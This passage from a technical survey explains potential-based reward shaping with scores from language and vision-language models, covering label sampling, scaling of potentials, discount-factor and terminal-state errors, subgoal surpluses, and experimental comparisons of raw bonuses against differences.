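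Sampling random pairs is easy in most simulators but not in the real world, where a robot has to reach a state before anyone can photograph it. Lin and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest alternating between training the agent and labelling new pairs. Müller and Kudenko alternate in this way in their robot-arm tasks.

Their agent first explores for 10,000 steps without shaping, and the program saves a camera image at every step. After that, the program repeats the following cycle every 4,000 steps:

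1. Draw 20 pairs of images uniformly at random from all those saved so far.
2. Ask the vision-language model once about each pair and add the answers to the earlier labels.
3. Continue training the score network on the whole set of labels.
4. Recompute the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.
5. Resume reinforcement learning and save the new images.

The agent's policy takes only numbers from the simulator as input, 18 in the Meta-World tasks and 59 in the kitchen, while the score network takes only an image. For Meta-World, Müller and Kudenko use a score network with four convolutional layers and images of 300 by 300 pixels. For the more cluttered kitchen, they use ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and slightly larger images.

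The researchers tried 5, 10, 20 and 40 labels per batch in the four Meta-World tasks to see how many the network needs. Five gave the worst results in every task, but the other three differed little. They chose 20, half as many as in the earlier system on which they based their design. Labels for the drawer and door tasks were no better than chance, so more of them could not have taught the network much about the goal. Five labels may have done worse than 10 in those tasks because a network trained on very few labels produces an erratic potential.

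They also tested a loss function intended for noisy labels. Cross-entropy penalises a confident disagreement with a label very heavily, even if the label is wrong. If the network gives the labelled preference a probability q of 0.01, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6, but the mean absolute error is 0.99. The effect on training differs even more. Cross-entropy changes the scores in proportion to 1 − q, which is 0.99 here, while absolute error changes them in proportion to q(1 − q), about 0.01. With absolute error, a label that strongly contradicts what the network has already learned therefore has almost no effect on training.

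The two losses performed about equally well in all four tasks. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to most of the wrong labels coming from the model's bias toward the second image. Since the program draws the images in random order, these errors flatten the potential by bringing the two scores closer together, but they don't change which score is higher. If 59.4 percent of the labels for a pair are correct, as they were on average in the button task, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.594/0.406) ≈ 0.38. At 90 percent, it would be 2.2.

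The first network in this design learns from only 20 labels. Zheng and colleagues, who also label the agent's experience during training, made only a few updates to their network each time new labels arrived until they had collected 25,000. They did this to avoid overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of a small sample. Their system sends messages to the language model in a separate process, so the agent never waits for an answer and training runs at 80 to 95 percent of its normal speed. Müller and Kudenko's loop stops for each batch, but it needs far fewer labels. It can also tolerate a poor first network, because policy invariance does not depend on the network's accuracy.

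### Reusing one potential for several tasks

A network trained to recognise an open drawer does not help with a task about a light switch. In *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead train one network per environment and reuse it for many tasks. Their prompt describes the environment but names no goal, so the language model judges which behaviour seems more useful in general.

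They collect the data with an exploration method called random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Over five million steps, they stop every 500,000 steps and save 50 episodes. From these they cut segments of five steps, describe them in words and ask the language model which of two segments it prefers. A segment's score is the sum of the potentials of its five states:

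u(segment) = Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + Φ(s₃) + Φ(s₄) + Φ(s₅).

The pairwise loss then works as before, with segments in place of single states. A single label doesn't show which of the five states made a segment better, so the network has to learn this from many overlapping comparisons. When the language model's output doesn't favor either segment, an extra loss term penalizes the difference between the two sums, so the comparison still provides information.

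The network is a small Transformer that takes recent observations and actions as input, along with the current state. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that this history helped. But the agent's value estimate uses only the current observation, so it cannot fully account for a potential that depends on earlier observations and actions.

The grid-world data for testing reuse came from tasks that never had a key or a purple object as the target. The potential still sped up learning when the agent had to find such objects. It also helped on maps of up to 30 by 30 squares and in two new kinds of task, visiting two objects in order and picking up an object. Policy invariance is especially valuable when a potential is reused, because the potential was not made for the new task. If it favours holding a key and the new task is to leave the key alone, it may slow the agent down, but it doesn't change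 the best policy.

Training the potential does not require expert data or a very strong language model, at least in simple worlds. In the grid world, data from a random agent was enough to speed up learning, and replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 made almost no difference. Both changes did more harm in Crafter, a survival game, when the agent had to make a wooden pickaxe. A random agent seldom gets far enough in that task to produce useful examples.

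The Crafter results are weaker evidence for a potential that needs no task, because the exploring agent also received the ordinary game reward, which is given for achievements such as making tools. The data therefore contained behaviour related to the later tasks, although the language model was not given those tasks.

### Errors that the network adds

A network gives a score to every state, even one unlike any in its training data. Suppose the network in the running example has seen only states from before the door opens, and it gives C a potential of 0.2 instead of 0.7. Opening the door then earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.22 instead of 0.23, which discourages the agent from entering the one room it has not explored. To find such states, the designer can train several networks from different starting weights and ask the language model for more labels where their scores differ widely.

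Labelling during training should correct these errors once the agent reaches the new states, but random sampling can make this slow. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that their method favours states the agent visits often. If 1 in 100 saved images shows the door open, only about 2 percent of random pairs include such an image. With 20 pairs sampled every 4,000 steps, such a pair would come up about once every 10,000 steps. The program could draw half of its images from the latest batch, or equal numbers from each stage of the task if it can distinguish the stages.

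More labels of the same kind may not help. Zheng and colleagues ran their language model on four GPUs instead of one, which roughly doubled the number of labels but did not significantly change the agents' performance. They suspect that many of the labels were redundant.

The distance between the two states in a pair also matters. Two random images from a 500-step episode are about 167 steps apart on average. The model can compare them more easily than neighbouring images, but the comparison gives little information about whether any single step was progress. Lin and colleagues use consecutive pairs, which match the single steps that a shaping reward is given for but are harder to judge. With a mixture of both, distant pairs would establish the overall order and close pairs would refine it, but none of these experiments tested a mixture.

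Retraining can also shift the scores of states that the new labels don't cover. The pairwise loss doesn't prevent the scores from drifting together, since adding 0.5 to all of them leaves every difference unchanged. Müller and Kudenko convert a score to a potential by applying a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and multiplying by 0.9. A state whose score drifted from 0 to 0.5 would see its potential rise from 0.45 to 0.56, even if its place in the order stayed the same. Subtracting the score of one fixed reference state from all the others would prevent this shared drift.

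The potential can also change while the weights stay fixed. In one version of their system, Zheng and colleagues subtract a mean from the network's output and divide by a standard deviation, updating both as the agent learns. If a designer did this to a potential, each update would change every state's potential. The designer should therefore freeze the mean and standard deviation along with the network.

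### Potentials written as code

If the simulator provides readable variables, such as the gripper's position or whether a door is open, the language model can write the potential as a program. The program needs no labels and always gives the same output for the same input. It can also guide the agent within a group of states, because it can calculate distances.

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ask GPT-4o for such a program in a single interaction. The model lists subtasks such as "Grasp object" and writes two functions, one that identifies the current subtask from the state and one that measures progress within it. In the running example, the potential could be (k + f)/3, where k is the number of finished subtasks and f is the finished fraction of the current one. Suppose the last room is 20 steps long, the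 agent is halfway across, and γ is 0.99. A step towards the goal earns about 0.008 and a step away earns −0.025. If the whole room had a single potential of 0.7, both steps would earn −0.007.

In two difficult robot tasks, agents trained with this method succeeded almost every time, while those trained with the earlier language-model methods succeeded less than 15 percent of the time. However, Zhang, Gao and colleagues also gave the policy the current subtask as an input, so the potential may not account for all of the improvement. *STO-RL* (2026) uses a similar function, which maps each state to a place in an ordered list of subgoals, to train agents on a fixed set of recorded data.

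Zhang, Li and colleagues tested code written by the language model alongside their preference network. The code is a function of the current observation and the last five steps. A program runs it on sample episodes, returns the results to the model and prompts the model to improve it, for 20 rounds. They found that further rounds tended to add unnecessary or inaccurate code. This method suffered more than their others from a weaker language model, and Llama-2 7B could not write working code. The code was also less stable than the preference network in some new kinds of task, and they could not use it in Crafter, where the agent sees only images.

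A more restricted option is to let the language model choose weights for components that a person has already written. Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, do this for teams of agents that gather food together. Their potential is a weighted sum,

Φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₆φ₆(s),

in which the weights add up to 1 and the components measure things such as exploration, approaching food and dividing targets among the agents. One language model diagnoses what is going wrong in training, and another proposes new weights. The program tries each proposal in a short training run and adopts it only if it beats a run with the old weights.

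This guards against bad suggestions but takes a lot of extra training. With Wu and colleagues' standard settings, the final agent trains for 2.05 million steps, while the initial diagnosis, the search for starting weights and the later trials together take about 11 million. In one of the harder settings, the average return over training was 0.32, compared with 0.25 for weights that a single language model chose once and 0.23 without shaping. Wu and colleagues do not claim policy invariance, because some components depend on a record of the episode, such as which areas the agents have visited.

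## Scaling the potential and computing the reward from differences

Once a table or score network has given every state a score, the program must scale the scores to suit the task's reward and turn them into shaping terms. This takes only a few lines of code, but a mistake in them can break policy invariance and may go unnoticed while the potentials are small.

### Keeping potentials below the goal reward

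Hounwanou and colleagues clamp each score to the range from 0 to 1 and multiply it by a positive constant. The constant preserves policy invariance because a multiple of a potential is also a potential. Clamping keeps the potential bounded but can erase differences between states. If a model used the wrong scale and scored states A, B and C at 10, 40 and 70, clamping would give all three a potential of 1. It is safer to treat a score outside the range as a failure and query the model again.

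For the output u(s) of a score network, which has no fixed range, Müller and Kudenko use the scaled sigmoid mentioned earlier,

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^−u(s)),

and set Φ(s) to 0 in terminal states. This preserves the order of the states and keeps every potential below 0.9. Their pseudocode uses the network's raw output as the potential, so anyone reimplementing the method should follow the equation instead.

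They chose 0.9 because their goal reward is 1 and they wanted the shaped reward for reaching the goal to stay positive. In a task that ends at the goal, the reward for the last step is 1 − Φ(s), which is then always more than 0.1. If the potentials in the running example were twice as large, C would have a potential of 1.4. The reward for entering G would be 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, and the reward for staying in C would be 0.9 × 1.4 − 1.4 = −0.14. Entering G would still be the better choice, because the penalty for staying recurs at every step. But after one try of each, a Q-learner whose estimates started at zero would prefer to stay, and it would keep staying until its estimate for staying fell below −0.4.

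In their 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko derive a general bound. If Q₀ is the starting Q-value, r the reward for an ordinary step and r_goal the reward for reaching the goal, the potential should satisfy

r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q₀.

A potential above the upper limit makes the learner lower its estimate of the move that first reaches the goal, and one below the lower limit makes it raise its estimate of a move that ends the episode elsewhere. With Q₀ = 0 and no reward before the goal, the potential should lie between 0 and 1. Potentials outside the limits affect only the speed of learning and leave the optimal policy unchanged.

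A sigmoid also squeezes high scores together. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the network's output from 0 to 1 earns 0.20, but a step that raises it from 5 to 6 earns −0.005. In general, a step with a positive potential at both ends earns a positive shaping reward only if the potential rises by more than

((1 − γ)/γ) × Φ(s).

The 2025 paper says that small improvements are more likely to go wrong where a positive potential is low, but this inequality, from the same paper, implies the opposite. The problem grows as the agent nears the goal. Dividing the network's outputs by a fixed number before applying the sigmoid helps. With a divisor of 3, a step from an output of 5 to an output of 6 earns a reward of 0.03.

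Müller and Kudenko recommend a potential that grows exponentially, with a base of 32. For scores x between 0 and 1, a designer could set the potential to 0.9 × 32ˣ⁻¹. The smallest improvement in x that earns a positive reward is the same at every score, about 0.003 when γ is 0.99. The drawback is weak guidance at the start. The potentials of A, B and C would be 0.04, 0.11 and 0.32, and picking up the key would earn only 0.06 instead of 0.26.

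### Adding a constant to every potential

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. The shaping term for an ordinary step becomes

γ(Φ(s′) + c) − (Φ(s) + c) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + (γ − 1)c.

A step into a terminal state changes by −c, because the terminal potential stays at zero. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted changes add up to

(γ − 1)c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻²) − γⁿ⁻¹c = −c.

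An agent that never finishes also receives −c in total. The constant therefore lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) nevertheless warns against calling this a uniform shift in episodic tasks, because it changes the immediate incentive to end an episode. The table shows the effect of c = −1 in the running example, where the potentials of A, B and C become −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3. The last row includes the goal reward.

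| Move | Shaped reward with c = 0 | Shaped reward with c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Stay in C | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| C to B | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| C to G | 0.30 | 1.30 |

With the original potentials, a Q-learner that starts with Q-values of zero and stays in C lowers its estimate for staying below zero, so it tries another move. With the lower potentials, the estimate rises, and the learner keeps staying until a random move takes it to G. This fits the result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* that shaping works like raising the starting Q-values by Φ. Adding a positive constant to Φ makes the learner optimistic about moves it has not tried, and adding a negative one makes it pessimistic.

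Negative potentials also reward every ending, including failures. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. The potential is −0.9 before the agent has the coffee and −1 afterwards, so ending the episode by breaking a decoration earns a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0. The optimal policy doesn't change, because doing nothing earns the same total. With γ = 0.9, waiting with the coffee earns 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 1.0. But a learner that has seen only a few steps compares 1.0 for breaking a decoration with 0.1 for waiting, so it may favor breaking one.

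Müller and Kudenko use the constant to correct for rewards and starting values that would otherwise obscure the shaping. In the notation above, their rule is

c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀.

In a grid world with a reward only at the goal, the Q-values started at −1, 0 or 1. In each case, only the constant given by this rule led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. Further tests used a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, on two standard control tasks with γ = 0.99. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and every step gives a reward of −1, the rule gives a constant of about −100. That constant produced the best policies, and the only other setting that solved the task reliably was using no constant.

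In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, the effect of the constant's sign is reversed. Zero and positive constants sped up learning, but with negative constants the agent could hardly balance the pole. This is as expected from the table, because a constant of −100 would add 100 to the reward for dropping the pole.

The rule gives c = 0 in the typical case, where the language model's scores range from 0 to 1, the only reward is at the goal, and Q-values start near zero. A designer needs a nonzero constant mainly when every step carries a penalty or a reward, and should then check how the constant affects failures that end the episode.

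### Normalising with running statistics

Normalising the language model's scores with a running mean and standard deviation changes a state's potential even when its score stays the same, as with the network outputs. Suppose B has a score of 0.4. Early in training, when most visited states are near the start, the mean might be 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.1, which gives B a potential of 2. Later, the mean might be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.2, which would give B a potential of −0.5. Both potentials also lie outside the designer's bounds.

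The program can score a sample of states before training and freeze the normalisation statistics it computes from those scores. Terminal states still get a potential of exactly zero, not a normalised score.

Some programs instead normalise the sum of the task reward and the shaping term. Bahrpeyma points out that this can change the balance between the two and suggests monitoring them separately. A changing divisor also prevents the potentials from fully cancelling in the telescoping sum. If the program divides by 0.20 when the agent enters B and by 0.25 when it leaves, B's potential adds 0.9 × 0.4/0.20 = 1.80 to the return and then subtracts only 0.9 × 0.4/0.25 = 1.44. A fixed divisor would avoid this. Subtracting a running mean from the rewards does more harm, because it raises or lowers the reward at every step and so changes the value of ending the episode.

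### Raw bonuses and missing discount factors

The running example shows why the program has to take differences. Suppose the agent instead receives a raw bonus equal to the score of the state it reaches. Staying in C gives a reward of 0.7 per step, for a discounted total of 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7, while entering G gives 1 and ends the episode, so the best policy is to open the door and never go through it. Shrinking the bonus would fix this only if the designer divided it by more than 7, or by more than 70 with γ = 0.99.

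A common shortcut is to reward the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ. With the original potentials, staying in C gives a reward of 0 and entering G gives 0.3, so the agent still goes to the goal. With the potentials doubled, entering G gives −0.4, so the agent stays in C, where the reward is still 0. Restoring γ changes the reward for staying to −0.14 per step, or −1.4 in total, so entering G is again better by 1, as in the original task.

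| Reward added | Potential of C | Staying in C forever | Entering G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bonus | 0.7 | 7 | 1 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The plain difference fails because it contains a small raw bonus:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

If an agent stays in state s forever, the extra part adds up to Φ(s). In C, this sum outweighs the goal reward only when Φ(s) exceeds 1.

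Keeping potentials below the goal reward therefore hides the error in this example, but it does not remove it. Suppose the agent can also enter a cupboard that the language model mistakes for progress and scores at 0.9, and the only way out leads back to A. Without γ, staying in the cupboard pays 0. Leaving it and taking the direct route to the goal pays

−0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.3 + 0.729 × 0.3 ≈ −0.07,

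so the agent stays in the cupboard. With γ, staying costs 0.9 and leaving costs only 0.17. A missing discount factor thus turns an ordinary mistake by the language model into a wrong policy. Lin and colleagues reward undiscounted score differences, and Müller and Kudenko note that their method can learn suboptimal policies as a result.

The same error arises when the shaping code and the learner use different discount factors, perhaps because each has its own default. If the shaping code uses γ₁ and the learner uses γ₂, every step adds an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). This is a raw bonus for being in high-scoring states if γ₁ is larger than γ₂, and a penalty if γ₁ is smaller.

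### The altered discount in the World Potential Model

Zhao and colleagues deliberately use two different discount factors. They compute each shaping term with γ = 0.99, but when they add up the rewards that follow an action, they discount by γρ per step, which is 0.9405 with ρ = 0.95. Because the two factors differ, the intermediate potentials no longer cancel. The table gives the weight of each quantity in the return from a step with n steps remaining.

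| Quantity | Weight | Value in their setting |
|---|---|---|
| Current potential | −1 | −1 |
| Potential k steps ahead, before the end | γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹ | 0.0495 for k = 1, 0.0285 for k = 10 |
| Final potential | γ(γρ)ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.167 for n = 30 |
| Task reward on the last step | (γρ)ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.169 for n = 30 |

They wanted the return to distinguish between attempts that end in the same way. In one of their examples, which sets γ to 1 for simplicity, one attempt reaches a potential of 1 on the first step and keeps it, and another reaches it only on the third step. The early attempt's return is higher by 1 − ρ², or about 0.10 when ρ is 0.95. If an attempt briefly loses its progress and then recovers it, its return is lower by ρ(1 − ρ), or about 0.05, than that of an attempt that never loses it. They acknowledge that the result is not the policy-invariant form of shaping. They used the same ρ for every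 task, without tuning it.

This preference can outweigh success. Suppose one attempt stays at a potential of 0.8 for 30 steps and then fails. Another stays at 0.1 for 29 steps and succeeds on the 30th, with a final potential of 1. Leaving out the current potential, which is the same for both, the failed attempt has a return of 0.69 and the successful one 0.41, so the first action of the failed attempt gets more credit. This can happen only when the model rates a dead end highly or the agent makes no visible progress until late in the task.

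Setting ρ to 1 would make the intermediate potentials cancel, but it would not fully restore invariance. The formula would still contain γⁿ times the final potential, because Zhao and colleagues do not set the potential to zero at the end of an attempt.

### Final states and time limits

If the potential isn't set to zero when an episode ends, failed episodes that finish in high-scoring states are rewarded. Suppose the running example has a limit of three steps, just enough for the direct route, and the program keeps C's potential when time runs out. An agent that walks to C and waits there gets a return of 0.729 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.41, compared with 0.71 for one that reaches the goal. Keeping C's potential therefore reduces the successful agent's lead from 0.81 to 0.30. If the potentials are doubled, the waiting agent gets 0.82 and the successful one 0.61, so waiting at C becomes the better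 policy.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero final potentials so that shaping has a stronger effect on learning speed, but this gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays unchanged. Grześ's rule keeps that guarantee by setting the potential to zero at the end of each trajectory. The same state can still have its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* explains that the potential then depends on time as well as on the state, and that the rule works even if episodes differ in length.

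However, a time limit is sometimes part of the task, as when a robot has to finish within a minute. Nothing after the limit counts in that case, so the last state is terminal and its potential should be zero. The agent should also observe how much time is left. Otherwise, staying in C brings a penalty of 0.07 on most steps and 0.7 on the last, and the agent can't observe what causes the difference.

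The limit may instead only interrupt an ongoing task so that the program can start a new episode. Many learners then add their own estimate of the future return from the last state, which is called bootstrapping. Under shaping, that estimate is V(s′) − Φ(s′), where V(s′) is the state's original value. The estimate already subtracts the potential of s′, so the last shaping term must include γΦ(s′) as usual to cancel it. The table shows the learner's target for staying in C on the last step before the limit, when its estimate for C is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

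| Potential of C at the limit | With bootstrapping | Without bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.07 + 0.27 = 0.20, correct for an interruption | −0.07, too high by 0.63 |
| 0 | −0.70 + 0.27 = −0.43, too low by 0.63 | −0.70, correct for a real ending |

The potential and the bootstrapping rule therefore have to change together. Setting every final potential to zero while still bootstrapping would penalize the agent for being close to the goal when time ran out.

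An experiment in the 2025 paper by Müller and Kudenko shows how a time limit can mislead a learner even when the potential is zero. They treated the 250-step limit in their grid world as a real ending. In the version where every step gives a reward of −1, with γ = 0.95, their rule for the constant gives about −20, which adds about 20 to the reward for any ending. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but others got stuck moving back and forth into the square where an earlier episode had run out of time. Treating the limit as an interruption would have removed the extra reward for running out of time.

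Some tasks end only at a step limit. In the robot-arm tasks of Müller and Kudenko, an episode always lasts 500 or 280 steps, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the object is in its goal position. The goal is therefore not a terminal state and should keep the score the network gives it. A potential of zero at the goal would still preserve the optimal policy, because it is a fixed value for that state, but it would guide the agent badly. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the network gives the goal a potential of 0.9. Setting that potential to zero would reduce the total reward for entering the goal from a state with potential 0.7 from 1.19 to 0.30, and the agent would receive 0.69 for moving back out.

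In such tasks, the zero rule can apply only to the last step, and only if the learner does not bootstrap there. A mistake on that step has little effect on the return from the start of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a leftover potential of 0.9 adds only 0.006 to that return after 500 steps, or 0.054 after 280. But it adds 0.89 to the return from one step before the limit, nearly as much as a step at the goal. Since the robot could go on holding the object in place, it is natural to treat the limit as an interruption, with the ordinary potential and bootstrapping.

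### When the subgoal changes

The potential that Hounwanou and colleagues use, Φ(s, g), depends on the current subgoal g as well as the state. As the running example has already shown, their algorithm scores both ends of a step against the old subgoal, which leaves a surplus when the subgoal changes. Adding up the shaping terms shows how large it is. If the terminal potential is zero, then

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ) − Φ(sₜ, gₜ)] = −Φ(s₀, g₀) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹[Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ) − Φ(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁)],

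where the sum on the right leaves out the final step. Each bracket on the right is zero while the subgoal stays the same. When it changes from g to g′ on arrival in s′, the surplus is γᵗ⁺¹[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)]. This is usually positive, because the agent has just completed the old subgoal and has barely started the new one.

An agent can exploit the surplus if it can make the subgoal change repeatedly, and the algorithm allows this because it asks the language model for a new plan at regular intervals. Suppose it replans every two steps. As before, the model scores A at 0.2 for getting the key, and B at 1.0 for getting the key but 0.2 for opening the door. It scores A at 0 for opening the door. The agent picks up the key, which again earns 0.7, and the subgoal changes to opening the door. The agent then drops the key, which earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the new plan tells it to get the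 key again. Repeating this forever is worth

(0.7 − 0.9 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.74.

If the model scores C at 1.0 for opening the door and 0.2 for reaching the goal, the direct route is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.8 ≈ 1.98, including the goal reward. The agent would therefore do better by fetching and dropping the key forever.

This contradicts the claim of policy invariance in Hounwanou and colleagues, whose proof has a gap. The proof applies the theorem of Ng and colleagues to pairs of a state and a subgoal, and it describes the shaping term as a telescoping difference of potentials over those pairs. That would be true of γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), but their definition and line 7 of their algorithm use g in both potentials. Their numerical test could not reveal the difference because its three-state task has no subgoals, so the two formulas give the same numbers.

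The correction is to compute the reward after the program has updated the subgoal:

r + γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

This means moving line 7 of the algorithm below the steps that check for completion and replan. Endlessly fetching and dropping the key is then worth −0.2, and the direct route is worth 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61.

The correction brings back the small penalty for picking up the key. A designer can turn this penalty into a reward by using the potential (k + f)/3 described earlier, where k is the number of finished subgoals and f is the model's score for the current one. A has a potential of 0.07 and B has 0.4, so picking up the key gives a reward of 0.29. Dropping it gives a reward of −0.34 if the program lowers the count when the new plan starts with the key again.

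### Tests for an implementation

Bahrpeyma recommends testing shaping systems for profitable cycles, for errors at terminal states and for their behaviour with deliberately misleading signals. For a potential built from a language model's answers, six checks cover the errors above:

1. Add up the shaping terms of a whole episode, using the learner's own discount factor. The sum should be −Φ(s₀) after a real ending and γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after an interruption. Include episodes in which the subgoal changes.
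2. Make the agent stand still. The shaping term should be (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is −0.07 in C. A result of 0 points to a missing discount factor, and 0.7 to a raw bonus.
3. Make the agent return to a state after n steps. The discounted sum should be (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). From A to B and back, it is 0.26 − 0.9 × 0.31 = −0.019.
4. Trigger every kind of ending, including failures and time limits, and check both the final potential and whether the learner bootstraps.
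5. Solve a small version of the task exactly, with and without shaping, and compare the optimal policies. Repeat this with the potentials reversed and with them multiplied by 20, since small potentials can hide a missing discount factor.
6. Log the task's own return next to the shaped return during training. In episodes that reach a real ending, the two should differ by exactly Φ(s₀) if both use the learner's discount factor.

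## Learning results with differences and with raw score bonuses

A correctly computed shaping term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but training may end long before the agent finds that policy. Only experiments can show which form of reward brings the agent closer to it. The most informative experiments test the same scores once as a raw reward and once as differences. Few experiments do this, and fewer still test the exact form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) alongside a separate task reward.

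### The same scores used in both ways

Zhang, Gao and colleagues used a progress function that GPT-4o had written as code for simulated robot arms, either directly as a reward or as a potential, with five random seeds. When the agents received the raw progress value, their success rate rose and then fell, while the reward they collected kept growing. The agents had evidently learned to earn progress rewards without finishing the task, like the agent in the running example that stays in C. The function is fixed code, so noisy answers cannot explain the decline.

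Lin and colleagues made a broader comparison in six environments. Three were grid worlds with no, one or two locked doors, and three were control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Inverted Pendulum), moving an arm to a target (Reacher) and making a one-legged robot hop forward (Hopper). They trained a score network on each language model's rankings, then rewarded agents with either the score of the current state or the change in score since the last state. They normalised the raw scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both rewards included a constant penalty per step, except in Reacher, where the penalty was for torque instead. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and the researchers ran each setting with five seeds.

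Their difference is not strictly shaping, because it omits the discount factor and replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it. Exact shaping could not have replaced that reward. With a terminal potential of zero, every policy would earn the same shaping return, −Φ(s₀), so the agent would have nothing to learn from except the step penalty. The experiment therefore shows whether differences make a better learned reward, but it does not test policy invariance.

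In the grid worlds, agents learned fastest and reached the highest final returns with differences when the rankings came from GPT-4, Llama-3 70B or a correct hand-written rule. With rankings from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, agents did not solve the worlds with locked doors using either differences or raw scores. In the control tasks, differences did better than raw scores in Reacher, and slightly better in Hopper with the two stronger models, but Lin and colleagues call the changes in these tasks insignificant.

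Raw scores did better than differences in Hopper with Mixtral and Llama-3 8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the prompt's focus on speed. That explains why the scores were poor, but not why the raw form did better, since both forms used the same scores. Another likely cause is that hopping has no end point. A robot that hops steadily has a roughly constant score, so it receives a reward at every step from the raw score but almost no reward from the difference. This can't be the whole explanation, since differences did slightly better with GPT-4's rankings. In strict shaping, the task's own reward would encourage steady hopping, so the problem would not arise.

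Lin and colleagues also tested how much each form depends on the step penalty. They used the world with one locked door, a score network trained on correct rankings, and three seeds per setting. With differences, the learning curves stayed close together as the penalty changed. With raw scores, many penalties stopped the agent from learning the task. For example, if a state near the goal has a normalised score of 1.5, a penalty of 0.1 still leaves the agent a reward of 1.4 for every step it waits there. The penalty has to exceed 1.5 before the reward for waiting becomes negative, and the penalty needed depends on the score network. With differences, waiting earns 0, so any penalty makes its reward negative. Differences also worked without a flat penalty when Lin and colleagues discounted later rewards by a standard factor such as 0.99.

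### Differences added to a task reward

Müller and Kudenko did add the exact shaping term to the task's own reward. They trained agents for up to a million steps with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns Q-values and a policy together, and compared four rewards:

- the sparse task reward alone
- a hand-designed reward based on distances, which uses information the score network does not have
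- the sparse reward plus a learned score, following an earlier method called RL-VLM-F
- the sparse reward plus the shaping term computed from such a score

The experiments used five runs per task for each reward. The learning curves show the discounted return from the sparse reward only, so an agent could not look successful just by collecting bonuses. The table compares the last two rewards with the sparse reward alone.

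| Task | Learned score added directly | Learned score used as a potential |
|---|---|---|
| Open window | Better | Better |
| Open microwave | Better | Better |
| Press button | Interfered with learning | Better, and ahead of the hand-designed reward |
| Turn on burner | Interfered with learning | Better |
| Flip light switch | Interfered with learning | Better |
| Open drawer | Worse | Slightly better |
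| Open door | Worse | Slightly better |

In the button and window tasks, all the shaped agents came close to the optimal policy within 200,000 steps. Learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable. In the drawer and door tasks, the two where the vision-language model's labels were no better than chance, the shaped agents performed much worse than those with the hand-designed reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that a few good labels, or more exploration in general, may explain the slight improvement in these two tasks.

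The raw score helped in the window task, where 54.7 percent of the labels were right, but hurt in the burner task, where 70.2 percent were right, so label accuracy does not predict where the raw score fails. Whether the errors give a high score to a state where the agent can linger probably matters more.

Using raw scores as bonuses is also fairly safe in these tasks, because the agent receives the goal reward of 1 at every step it holds the object in place. Müller and Kudenko list a sigmoid output for the learned score, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The agent therefore earns at least 1 per step at the goal and at most 1 anywhere else. Large errors in the raw score can still mislead the agent. Suppose the network gives the starting state 0.9 but gives the goal and every state on the way 0.2. With γ = 0.99, staying at the start has a discounted return of 90, while walking 50 steps to the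 goal and remaining there returns 20 from the scores and 60.5 from the goal reward, or 80.5 in total. If the starting state had a score of 0.7, going to the goal would be better.

Agents with a learned score kept their latest 200,000 steps for replay, while agents with the sparse or hand-designed reward kept a million. Some of the gain over the sparse reward could come from this difference, which does not affect the comparison between the two learned rewards.

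### How accurate the labels need to be

Müller and Kudenko used artificial labels in the door task to vary accuracy directly. A program ranked each pair of images by the true distances, then reversed the label with probability 1 − a, where a is the chosen accuracy.

More accurate labels led to faster learning, and accuracies of 0.6 and above improved on the sparse reward. As noted earlier, Müller and Kudenko give conflicting accounts of accuracies below 0.5, reporting both an early deficit and better results than the sparse reward.

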